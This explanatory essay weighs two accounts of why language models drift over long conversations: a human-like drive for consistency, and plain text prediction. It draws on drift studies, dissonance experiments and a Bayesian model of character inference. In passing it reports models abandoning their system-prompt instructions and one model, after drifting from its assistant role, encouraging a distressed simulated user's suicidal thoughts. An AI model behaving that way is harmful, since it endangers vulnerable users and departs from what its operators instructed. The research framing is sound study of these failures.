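# Motivated self-consistency and predictive coherence as explanations of drift in language models

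## What is drift, and what are the two explanations of it?

Drift is a change in a language model's behaviour over a conversation, away from how it behaves at the start of a fresh one. An assistant may stop following instructions that it followed at first, or end up arguing for a view that it first offered as a passing thought. People show something like the second pattern. They tend to bring their attitudes and later acts into line with what they have already said and done, and psychologists usually explain this by discomfort, self-esteem or identity. The cause in language models is much less clear. Perhaps something in the model works as those human motives do. Or perhaps a system that has learned to predict text stays consistent without them, because text is usually consistent with what came before it.

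### How an assistant produces its replies

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Developers first train the network on a large collection of books, articles, code and forum posts, solely to predict the next token. A network with only this training is called a base model. To continue a story well, a model has to represent what the characters believe and want, much as a novelist does. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself.

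A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot. A developer formats the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", puts a person's question in the user's turn, and has the model write the assistant's turn. The model is still predicting the next words of a document, which is now a transcript. Developers then post-train the model, which means training it further on such dialogues to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines the character the model writes, but that the model is still predicting a document, so the Assistant remains "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". They are unsure how complete this account is, and they leave open whether the network also has some agency of its own behind the character.

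The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next word. It usually starts with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from whoever runs the service, followed by the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. When an assistant writes its tenth reply, its first nine are part of the text it is continuing.

A session is one continuous conversation or task with its own context. Talking to a model does not change the network, so every session starts from the same place unless text or new training carries something over. Products that seem to remember a user save notes and paste them into the next context, and a developer can also train a model on old conversations. A reset clears the earlier conversation from the context. Compaction replaces a long context with a summary, from which the model continues.

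### Measurements of drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction always to reply in French. To test a given round, they took the conversation up to that point, replaced the latest user message with a fixed probe question, and had a short program score the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. They wrote 100 system prompts and averaged over 200 conversations. LLaMA2-chat-70B, a leading open model of the time, followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen and could only pick up from that copy's messages.

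Much stronger models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Four models acting as judges rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns without correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

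In both experiments the models departed from a role that an instruction had just given them. A model can also depart from the character its developer trained into it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The main direction of variation in that activity ran from assistant-like roles to theatrical and fantastical ones. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

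Researchers disagree on how far drift goes. *Drift No More?* (2025) separates context drift, the loss or corruption of relevant information, from alignment drift, a departure from intended policies or values. It treats context drift as a random process that settles at some level, and it measures the distance between a model's word probabilities and those of a reference model that keeps to the goal. The ratings that Leins and colleagues collected were still falling at turn 28. Both results can be true, since the first concerns distance from an outside reference and the second concerns change from the start of the conversation. The behavioural definition above covers all of these cases without assuming a cause.

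### A preference that hardens

Suppose a user is redecorating her kitchen and asks an assistant whether green or cream would look better. The assistant answers that both would work but that it leans slightly towards green because the cupboards are already pale. The conversation moves on to tiles and worktops. Ten turns later, the user mentions that her flatmate would prefer cream. The assistant now writes that it has favoured green from the start, that cream would look washed out beside those cupboards, and that the flatmate may come round once she sees a sample. Nobody has given the assistant a new reason to prefer green. If the user had described the same kitchen and her flatmate's preference in a new session and asked what to do, the assistant would have told her that cream was a good choice.

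The first explanation of the gap between those two answers is motivated self-consistency, the idea that inconsistency with one's own past acts creates a state that one is driven to remove. This idea comes from human psychology. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger (1957) proposed that a poor fit among the things a person knows or believes, including beliefs about their own behaviour, is "a motivating factor in its own right", and he compared it with hunger. Scientific American's *Cognitive Dissonance* (1962) adds that food is nearly always available but a way to resolve a contradiction may not be, so dissonance can last a long time.

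Festinger used the word "dissonance" for both an inconsistency and the discomfort it produces. Vaidis and Bran (2019), in *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, object that this is like having one word for going without food and for being hungry. They divide the process into an inconsistency, a state that the inconsistency arouses, and the regulation of that state. Regulation can ease the state without resolving the inconsistency. Someone who has argued against their own opinion can change the opinion, but they can also leave it as it is and decide that the matter is trivial, deny responsibility for what they did, or affirm a value they care about.

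This yields a definition of motive that applies to machines as well as to people. A motive is a state that inconsistency raises, that causes repair, and that something other than repair can relieve. Without the last condition, a spreadsheet that recalculates its totals whenever a figure changes would come close to having a motive. That condition also makes the explanation testable. If a state of this kind lies behind the assistant's defence of green, relieving it in some unrelated way should soften the defence, even with the earlier remark about green still in the context. The way has to be unrelated because telling the assistant that paint colours hardly matter would also change what a sensible reply would be, and so would soften the next reply on any explanation.

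The definition is functional, meaning that it concerns what a state does. Neither explanation depends on whether the state feels like anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) treat emotion the same way in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as "desperate" or "blissful", and artificially strengthening these patterns changed the model's stated preferences and behavior. They call the result "functional emotions" and add that it does not imply any subjective experience.

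The second explanation, predictive coherence, is that a model stays consistent because consistent text is the most likely continuation for the character it is writing. In the transcripts, novels and forum threads that models learn from, a speaker who leans towards green early on usually still prefers it later, and often more firmly once somebody disagrees. The remark about green therefore raises the probability of a later defence of green, by the same computation that makes a character who limps early in a story likely to limp later. On this account, no tension builds up between the two replies that the model needs to relieve. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for an analogue of the human drive for consistency in OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, they call this rival explanation a "context window effect".

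The kitchen conversation alone does not show which explanation is correct, because both predict that the assistant will stick to its earlier opinion. Vaidis and Bran make a similar criticism of psychologists, who have often seen people's attitudes change and concluded that dissonance must have caused the change. Attitude change is a form of regulation, the last step of the dissonance process, and observing it does not establish that the step before it occurred.

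### Positions in between

Some accounts of consistency involve the self but no discomfort. Self-perception theory, as Lehr and colleagues note, does away with the idea of dissonance as discomfort. In this theory, people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would. A man who notices that he always takes the stairs may conclude that he likes exercise. An assistant could similarly treat its earlier reply as evidence that it is the sort of assistant that prefers green. This is close to predictive coherence, and may be one way prediction works, but it is a narrower claim. It requires inferring a speaker's attitude from an act, so it should matter whether the act was the speaker's own and whether the speaker had any choice. Predictive coherence in the broad sense also covers tone, vocabulary and subject matter, which can persist without anyone inferring an attitude.

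In the other intermediate position, the simulated motive, the model predicts text, as in predictive coherence, but the character it predicts behaves as if it disliked inconsistency. Human writing includes many people who get defensive when caught in a contradiction, and a model that has learned to write such people may write its Assistant as one of them. This is compatible with the account of Marks and colleagues, who think it reasonable to ascribe beliefs and goals to the character even where it would be rash to ascribe them to the network. A simulated motive could pass some of the tests for a real one. For example, a character who is defensive about paint might relax after a compliment on another subject, as people do.

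The simulated motive then differs from motivated self-consistency mostly in where the state is kept. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that the Assistant has an emotional state held in persistent neural activity. The patterns they identified follow the emotion relevant at each point in the text. The model can still keep track of how a character has been feeling by drawing on what it computed for earlier parts of the context. A simulated dislike of inconsistency could work the same way, with the conversation as its only store.

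### When the instruction fades

A rival to all of these positions does not involve consistency. Some drift may occur because the original instruction loses influence as the context grows. A model draws on earlier words through "attention", a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much each word contributes to the next prediction. With equal weights, an instruction of P words followed by t further words would have a share of P/(P + t). An instruction of 200 words would receive a tenth of the attention after 1,800 more words and a hundredth after 19,800, even though all of it would still be in the context. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this kind of loss by placing the same human-written passage after two different prompts and comparing the network's internal states along the passage. In trained models, the difference between the states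 shrank roughly as t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers, so each doubling of the text removed a little over a third of the remaining difference.

The evidence that fading attention causes the drift people observe is less firm. Xiang tested only small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on passages of up to about 2,000 tokens. In one part of a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that the system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level within each reply and dropped between turns, which the simple formula does not predict. They offer fading attention as a hypothesis. Forcing their larger model to attend more to the prompt improved its adherence, but that might help regardless of what caused the drift. When Leins and colleagues repeated the full description of the student during the conversation, the later decline slowed by 35 to 38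 percent but did not stop. However, each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply, so the remaining decline is weak evidence against fading attention.

Fading explains well why a chatbot stops replying in French. It explains the kitchen example less well, because the assistant moved towards something it had written itself, unless some general instruction to be even-handed had worn off along the way. The two processes can also work together. Xiang distinguishes what the internal state retains of a prompt from what the generated text retains, and the second can last after the first has dwindled. As an instruction weakens, the earlier replies have more influence on what comes next.

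The other speaker can also cause a model to drift, regardless of what the model has said before. The chatbots in the early experiment took on their partners' instructions. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate for 20 turns. They found that copies of the same model settle into that model's own style, while two different models pull each other away from their own styles, often one more than the other. An experiment on self-consistency therefore has to hold the instructions and the partner's messages fixed and vary only what the model has said.

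## Why do people stay consistent with what they have said and done?

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on people since the 1950s. In the best known, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) varied what people said and how much they were paid to say it. At Stanford, 71 male students spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, and another half hour giving 48 square pegs one quarter turn after another. The experimenter then pretended that the study was about expectations, and that the assistant who normally told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were had not turned up. He offered some students one dollar, and others twenty, to fill in. The next participant, who secretly worked for the experimenters, said that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the students assured her that it was very interesting.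 A control group did the tasks but never spoke to her.

Afterwards an interviewer asked each student how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The interviewer did not know which group the student was in and appeared to be unconnected with the experiment. The control group's average rating was −0.45, and the twenty-dollar group's was only slightly higher, at −0.05. The one-dollar group's average was +1.35. If a reward made people like what they had said, the twenty-dollar group should have given the highest ratings.

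Festinger's theory predicts this order. Let D be the total weight of everything a person knows that conflicts with the statement, and C the total weight of everything that fits with having made it. The size of the dissonance then depends on D/(D + C). Suppose the dullness of the tasks has a weight of 4, one dollar a weight of 1 and twenty dollars a weight of 12. The ratio is 4/5 for the students paid one dollar and 4/16 for those paid twenty. Neither group can take back the statement, but they can reduce the dissonance by deciding that the pegs were quite interesting, and the students paid one dollar are under more pressure to do so.

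The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 others. Seven of those 11 came from the one-dollar group, including two who had told the woman the truth and one who had refused the money. People who won't say something false are probably also the least likely to come to believe it, so leaving them out may have raised that group's average. Even if the result holds, the ratings show that opinions changed but not why. Psychologists later proposed discomfort, self-esteem and identity as causes, and others proposed that no motive was involved.

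### Discomfort

If inconsistency makes people tense, they should be able to mistake the source of the tension. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, used this idea to test for a tension they could not observe directly. They gave male freshmen a pill with no active ingredient, supposedly for a separate experiment. Some students expected it to make them tense, some expected it to relax them, and some expected to feel nothing. The students then wrote in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, a policy they opposed. Half had been reminded that they were free to refuse, and the other half had been instructed to write.

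Among students who expected no effect from the pill, those given a free choice moved further towards supporting the ban than those given none. This difference almost disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense, and grew among those who expected it to relax them. Average agreement among students with a free choice was 9.1 on a 31-point scale when they expected no effect, 3.4 when they expected tension and 13.4 when they expected relaxation. Students who felt tense could blame the pill rather than the essay if they expected it to cause tension, but if they expected it to relax them, they had good reason to think something was badly wrong.

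The pill left the tension in place but supplied another apparent cause for it, so changing one's mind about the ban no longer looked like a remedy. Cooper, Zanna and Taves (1978) came closer to relieving the tension itself. They gave students real drugs and told them the pills were inactive. A sedative almost eliminated the attitude change that followed writing an essay by choice, and a stimulant increased it. This result meets the last condition in the earlier definition of a motive, since a sedative gives no information about the essay's topic and resolves no contradiction.

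Elliot and Devine (1994) tested whether the state is unpleasant, which the evidence above does not establish, by asking people how they felt. Students wrote in favour of a rise in tuition fees and rated how uneasy, bothered or uncomfortable they felt, either before or after they could state their opinion of the rise. Those who rated their feelings first reported more discomfort than those who had already moved their opinion towards the essay, as one would expect if changing their opinion had relieved the discomfort.

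Researchers also disagree about what causes the discomfort. Scher and Cooper, in *Motivational Basis of Dissonance*, found signs of dissonance in people who felt responsible for a bad outcome, even when they had written an essay that agreed with their own views. On that reading, the students at Stanford were troubled by having misled a stranger rather than by their inconsistency. Harmon-Jones and colleagues (1996) replied with experiments in which people wrote that they liked an unpleasant drink and then threw the paper away. Those given a free choice still came to rate the drink more favourably, although nobody had read what they wrote. The groups had only ten or eleven people each, but if the result is right, inconsistency alone can cause the discomfort.

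### Self-esteem

Elliot Aronson argued in the 1960s that dissonance arises when an act conflicts with a person's view of themselves as decent and sensible. Telling a stranger that a dull task is fun would trouble an honest person but not a habitual liar, even though both have contradicted themselves equally. Claude Steele went further in the 1980s, proposing in his self-affirmation theory that people want to see themselves as good and competent overall, and can satisfy that want without dealing with the act that threatened it.

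Steele and Liu (1983) tested this by having students write essays against their own views and then, before asking for their opinions, giving some of them a questionnaire about values that mattered to them. The students who completed the questionnaire did not shift their opinions toward what they had written. In another of Steele's experiments, people chose between two record albums that they had ranked almost equally. People usually rate the chosen album higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. Science students who put on a white lab coat before the second rating did not change their ratings in this way, while business students in the same coat did. The coat was unrelated to music, but it reminded the science students of something they were proud of.

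The questionnaire and the coat provide the kind of unrelated relief that the definition of a motive requires. If a student had merely inferred from her own arguments that she must favour a tuition rise, a questionnaire on her values would not change that evidence, so it should not change her conclusion.

The affirmation does have to be unrelated to the act. Blanton and colleagues (1997) showed this with students who had written an uncaring essay about services for disabled people. Praise for their creativity reduced the attitude change, but praise for their compassion increased it, presumably because it reminded them of the standard they had just broken. This also helps to reconcile Aronson and Steele, who make opposite predictions about people with high self-esteem. Aronson expects them to change more, because a bad act is further from their view of themselves, and Steele expects them to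 change less, because they have more good qualities to draw on. Which happens may depend on what a person is thinking about at the time.

*The reinstatement of dissonance and psychological discomfort following failed affirmations* reports an experiment that suggests a questionnaire or a compliment does more than distract people from the essay. Participants who affirmed a value and then received feedback that contradicted the affirmation reported more discomfort than participants whose affirmation stood. The feedback should have been at least as distracting as the questionnaire, so distraction alone would not explain why the discomfort came back.

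### Identity and commitment

Some people prefer consistency even when it is unflattering. In William Swann's theory of self-verification, people want others to see them as they see themselves. Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) offered people a choice between meeting someone who had judged them favourably and someone who had judged them unfavourably. People with a low opinion of themselves tended to choose the critic, whereas a need for self-esteem would have led them to choose the favourable judge. Asked to think aloud as they decided, many said that the critic seemed to know them, or that the meeting would go more smoothly with someone who knew what to expect. Swann argues that a stable view of oneself makes the social world predictable, so this motive is partly a wish for predictability.

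Robert Cialdini's principle of commitment, from his book *Influence* (1984), holds that people who have taken a stand feel pressure from themselves and from others to act in line with it. The pressure is strongest when they took the stand actively, publicly, with some effort and without coercion. Other people also think better of a consistent person. Cialdini adds that consistency saves people from weighing a matter again once they have decided, a benefit that does not depend on their feeling any discomfort.

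Freedman and Fraser (1966) provided the standard demonstration in *Compliance Without Pressure*. They telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing everything in it. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who received only the large request. In a second experiment, they asked householders to put a big, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. When this was the first request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had agreed about two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. Among people who had instead signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, 47 percent agreed to the large sign, although the cause and the task were different and a different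 person made the second request.

In the last case, the small request must have changed something more general, because signing a petition about litter does not commit anybody to a view about road safety. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people had come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things, but they did not measure this. Later reviews found that small requests had a weaker and less regular effect. Freedman and Fraser also did not try to relieve any pressure to be consistent, so their experiments do not show a motive by the definition used here. A change in what people believe about themselves would explain the results just as well as a wish to live up to that belief.

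### Explanations without a motive

Daryl Bem built self-perception theory on that kind of belief. He limited it to cases where the inner signs of an attitude are weak or ambiguous. A person is then "functionally in the same position as an outside observer" (quoted in Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024, *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*). Someone watching the Stanford experiment would think that a speaker paid twenty dollars made the remark for the money, and that a speaker paid one dollar was more likely to mean it. If the speakers reason about themselves in the same way, the one-dollar group will report more enjoyment without having felt any tension.

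Bem (1967) tested the first half of this argument by describing the experiment to other students, who had not done the tasks, and asking them to guess a participant's rating. Their average guesses were −1.56 for the control group, +0.52 for one dollar and −1.96 for twenty. They put the two paid groups in the same order that Festinger and Carlsmith found, although they had no discomfort to relieve. *Attitude change and attitude attribution* reports a later experiment with a dull task, which paired each participant with an observer who watched the tasks and the insincere remarks. The observers' estimates closely followed the participants' own ratings across most variations in payment and consequences. But the observers guessed that people with a free choice had enjoyed the task least, which is the opposite of what Bem's reasoning implies.

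Matching guesses show only that self-observation could produce the result, since a good observer may also predict the effects of discomfort correctly. Critics also pointed out that participants knew how they had felt about the tasks beforehand, while Bem's guessers did not. Bem and McConnell (1970) replied that people often forget how they used to feel. The two researchers asked students to recall an opinion given a week earlier, and those who had since written an essay against it tended to report their new opinion as the old one.

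Self-perception can draw on appearance as well as actions. In the Proteus effect, people in virtual reality behave in ways that fit their avatar's appearance. Martin Coesel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with tall avatars proposed more selfish splits of a sum of money than people with short ones. Many researchers explain the effect with Bem's theory, though Coesel and colleagues question this explanation.

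Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that dissonance and self-perception are both correct, but for different kinds of act. They had students write in support of a political position somewhat different from their own. Some students defended a position they still found acceptable, and others defended one just outside that range. Some were also told that the small booth they sat in might make them tense. Both kinds of essay changed attitudes, but blaming the booth removed the change when the position was unacceptable and made no difference when it was acceptable. So discomfort seems to cause the change when people contradict themselves, and inference from their own behaviour seems to cause it when they go a little further in a direction they were already willing to take. Each group had only eight students, so the boundary between the two cases is rough.

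The kitchen conversation falls on the second side of that boundary, because the assistant went further in the direction it already leaned and contradicted nothing it had said before. On this account, a person who did the same would be a poor example of dissonance. The evidence for a motive is strongest when people argue against their own views, so a comparable test would have to get a model to argue against a view it already holds.

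A third family of explanations treats consistency as a property of the whole set of a person's beliefs. Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive Dissonance Reduction as Constraint Satisfaction*, represented each belief as a unit in a small network. The unit's activation a measures how strongly the person accepts or rejects the belief, and the weight w of the link between two units is positive if the beliefs support each other and negative if they conflict. The overall consistency of the network is

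C = Σ w_ij a_i a_j,

summed over all linked pairs. The program adjusts the units little by little in whichever direction raises C, and some units resist change more than others.

In a toy version of the Stanford experiment, "I said it was fun" is fixed at 1, because the student cannot undo it. "It was fun" starts at −0.5 and has a link of +1 to the first belief, so the pair contributes −0.5 to C. Raising the second belief to +0.5 raises the contribution to +0.5, so the network moves the belief upward. A payment can be added as a rival reason for the remark, with a link of −0.8 to "it was fun". If one dollar has an activation of 0.05 and twenty dollars an activation of 1, the net pull on the student's opinion is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 for one dollar and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for twenty. Shultz and Lepper's more careful versions reproduced the results of several classic experiments.

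A network like this always repairs inconsistency, much like the spreadsheet mentioned earlier, but nothing in it corresponds to relief. Adding an unlinked unit for "I am a good scientist" would change nothing, so the basic model does not explain the effect of the laboratory coat. It does show that a system that only settles into the most consistent state available can explain much of the human evidence, including the effect of payment.

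*A Theory of Predictive Dissonance* (Kaaronen, 2018) explains people's drive for consistency in terms of prediction. It builds on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and works to reduce its errors, either by revising its expectations or by acting to make them come true. People who think of themselves as honest, for example, expect to hear themselves tell the truth. If they lie, they can reduce the resulting error by deciding that what they said was not really a lie. Kaaronen argues that such errors can arise at every level, from sensory perception to beliefs about oneself, and that dissonance is part of the same process. The proposal is theoretical and does not rest on a new experiment. If it is right, a person's drive for consistency is a way of predicting, which makes it hard to distinguish people from machines simply by saying that people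 have motives and machines predict.

People would still differ from language models in how an error affects them after it arises. In Kaaronen's account, the error remains as a signal that drives further changes until something reduces it. A language model's prediction errors change the network during training but not during a conversation, so any lasting pressure towards consistency in a conversation would have to come from something the model computes as it reads.

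### The 2024 replication

Most of the experiments described so far had fewer than 25 people in each group, and since about 2010 psychologists have learned that many results of this sort do not replicate. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the central procedure on a much larger sample. In this procedure, which grew out of the dollar experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and they are reminded that they may refuse instead of being offered a small payment. People who are free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their opinion more.

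The replication involved 39 laboratories in 19 countries and 4,898 students. Its model was a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper with ten people in each group. Vaidis and colleagues published their plan in advance, and had experts approve it before collecting data. Most of the students took a survey of their opinions at least a week beforehand. In the laboratory, they heard that a university committee was considering an unpopular policy, in nearly all cases a large rise in tuition fees. One group received a reminder that taking part was voluntary, agreed to continue, and wrote arguments in favour of the rise. A second group wrote the same arguments on instruction. A third had a free choice but suggested other policies for the committee to look into, which contradicted nothing they believed. These were the averages:

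| | Free choice, contrary essay | Instruction, contrary essay | Free choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
| How uncomfortable they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

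Free choice made no difference to people's opinions. The reminder made students feel freer, but support for the rise differed between the first two groups by −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The corresponding effect in the experiment by Croyle and Cooper was about 2.4 standard deviations. Students who had argued for the rise supported it more than those who had written on a neutral topic, but the effect was small, at 0.26 standard deviations, and the average student remained firmly against the rise. Nearly half of the one-point shift also occurred in the neutral group, so arguing against one's opinion accounts for only about half a point.

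The first two groups also felt equally conflicted, and more so than the neutral group. This fits Festinger's original theory, in which inconsistency matters and choice has no special role. It does not fit a pure self-perception account, under which the students should feel nothing in particular and a remark made on instruction should be weaker evidence of an attitude than one made freely. However, students who felt more uncomfortable or more conflicted while writing ended up less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what would be expected if discomfort caused the change. One possible reason is that they reported their feelings after stating their opinions, when those who had changed their minds might already have felt better and remembered the writing as easier. Another is that people who strongly oppose a policy dislike arguing for it and are hard to persuade.

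Vaidis and colleagues also consider self-persuasion. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith already knew of experiments in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who heard one or read one aloud. Self-persuasion requires neither discomfort nor any inference about oneself, and it would work the same with or without a free choice, which is what the laboratories found. On this explanation, the discomfort in the first two groups would be real but would not have changed anyone's mind.

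Defenders of the theory had several replies, which Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer on behalf of the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that the group without a choice may also have experienced dissonance because it felt too free, since its average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. Sleegers and colleagues compared this average with those of earlier experiments. It was higher than most, but nine earlier studies had reported even higher averages and still presented their results as support for the theory.

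Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student had felt instead of the student's assigned group. Students who wrote the contrary essay moved towards its position only if they reported high freedom of choice. This is the best evidence in the replication for the traditional view, but it is a correlation. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, students with strong opinions may have felt less free when writing the essay and also been less willing to change their minds. Random assignment is meant to rule out this sort of explanation, and the comparison between the randomly assigned groups showed no effect.

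Other objections concerned the pandemic, the length of the essays and a short unrelated task that students did first. Sleegers and colleagues answer the last objection well. People are nearly always doing something just before they contradict themselves, so if a brief task could remove the effect of choice, the effect could hardly ever occur outside a laboratory.

They also reviewed 104 earlier studies that had used essays and varied the amount of choice. Half had 13.5 people or fewer per group, and none had registered a plan in advance. A study would need 86 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and none of the 104 had that many. So many consistent successes from such small studies suggest that some failures went unpublished.

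The replication weakens the case for a human motive, although it did not test the effects of a misleading pill, a sedative or an affirmation. Zanna and Cooper's pill study assumed the effect of free choice, which 39 laboratories together could not produce, so it is hard to put much trust in its result. The studies were also small. Zanna and Cooper had ten students in each group, and Steele and Liu had as few as six in one of their experiments. There is good evidence that people shift a little towards what they have argued, and that arguing against their own views makes them uncomfortable. It is still plausible that the discomfort causes the shift, but the evidence for this comes mainly from small experiments from the 1970s to the 1990s.

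## How could text prediction alone keep a character consistent?

Text prediction would give a language model some consistency without any motive, because each word the model produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. The model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next word given the first n words. After the software draws a word using these probabilities, the model computes P(wₙ₊₂ | w₁ … wₙ₊₁), which also depends on the drawn word.

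Suppose the assistant's first reply about the kitchen has reached the words "I lean slightly towards", and the model gives "green" a probability of 0.6 and "cream" 0.4. If the model samples "green", it is then continuing a sentence in which the assistant leans towards green, so reasons for green, such as the pale cupboards, become likely. Sampling "cream" would have made reasons for cream likely instead. Either way, the remark and its reasons stay in the context, so a preference that the assistant defends at length ten turns later may have begun as little more than a random choice between two words.

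*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person would pick an object and keep to it, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the objects it could still name. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits everything it has said. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which would not happen if it had settled on one at the start. A chatbot that keeps hidden notes is an exception, because it can write an object down there, and the notes become part of its context.

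### Inferring who is speaking

Shanahan and colleagues think of a chatbot's character in the same way as the object. Many characters are compatible with the opening of a conversation, and each further line makes some of them less likely. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(character | text) ∝ P(character) × P(text | character).

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the character before seeing any of the text. The second is the likelihood, the probability that this character would produce the text. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each product by the sum of the products over all characters gives the character's probability. The prediction for the next line is then an average of what the characters would say, weighted by how probable each now is.

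Suppose there are only two possible characters, a cautious assistant with a prior of 0.95 and an opinionated one with a prior of 0.05. The cautious assistant produces an opinionated line with probability 0.1, and the opinionated one with probability 0.6. After one opinionated line, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the probability of the opinionated character rises to 0.03/0.125 = 0.24. Each further opinionated line multiplies the odds of that character by six.

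| Opinionated lines so far | Probability of the opinionated character | Probability that the next line is opinionated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

The last column shows the change a user would notice. After three opinionated lines, a fourth is more than four times as likely as the first one was, although nothing in the calculation corresponds to discomfort. The network doesn't need to contain a list of characters or carry out this division, because the formula describes a good predictor's predictions, however it arrives at them. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether models represent their possible characters explicitly.

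How strongly a line favors one character over another depends on how much more likely that character was to produce it under the circumstances. Suppose the user has just demanded a firm answer, and that a cautious assistant would then give one with probability 0.8 and an opinionated assistant with probability 0.9. The same line then raises the probability of the opinionated character only from 0.05 to about 0.056. Bem reasoned the same way about the speaker who was paid twenty dollars. So if a model shifts its views more after a statement it was free to refuse, that is weak evidence of a motive, because inference about the speaker predicts the same shift.

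### Why runs lock in without drifting on average

The table covers only conversations where opinionated lines have already appeared, and doesn't show how often that happens. If the model draws its lines from its own mixture of the two characters, the first line is opinionated with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.125. In those conversations, the probability of the opinionated character rises from 0.05 to 0.24. In the other 87.5 percent, a cautious line lowers it to 0.02/0.875, or about 0.023. The average over both cases is 0.125 × 0.24 + 0.875 × 0.023 = 0.05, the same as the starting probability.

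This does not depend on the numbers. Write c for a character and x for a possible next line. The expected new probability of c is the sum, over all x, of

P(x) × P(c) P(x | c) / P(x).

P(x) cancels, which leaves P(c) times the sum of P(x | c) over all lines, and that sum is one.

Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. It can still move a long way in a single run. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies a theorem by Joseph Doob, which shows that such predictions converge in each run, but to a limit that varies randomly between runs. Out of a thousand long conversations in the example, about 50 would end with a thoroughly opinionated assistant and 950 with a thoroughly cautious one. Someone who read one of the 50 would see the assistant become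 more and more opinionated, even though the average share of opinionated lines across all thousand would be one in eight at both the start and the end.

Self-conditioning alone therefore makes each run settle into a pattern, with different runs diverging. Yet much of the measured drift goes in the same direction across runs, so something other than self-conditioning must supply the direction. Ko and Geiping repeated some of their debates between copies of one model with different random draws, and the conversations ended with much the same style and content each time. The pull towards each model's own style also appeared when the copies had no side to argue. Ko and Geiping recount a more striking case from Anthropic, in which pairs of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols in more than 90 percent of conversations.

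One possible source of drift is the other speaker. The expected value stays fixed only if every line comes from the model's own predictions, and a user's messages do not. A user who keeps asking for firm opinions pushes every conversation in the same direction. Two copies of one model may also push each other in a consistent direction, because each expects human-like text in the user's turn but reads an assistant's prose instead.

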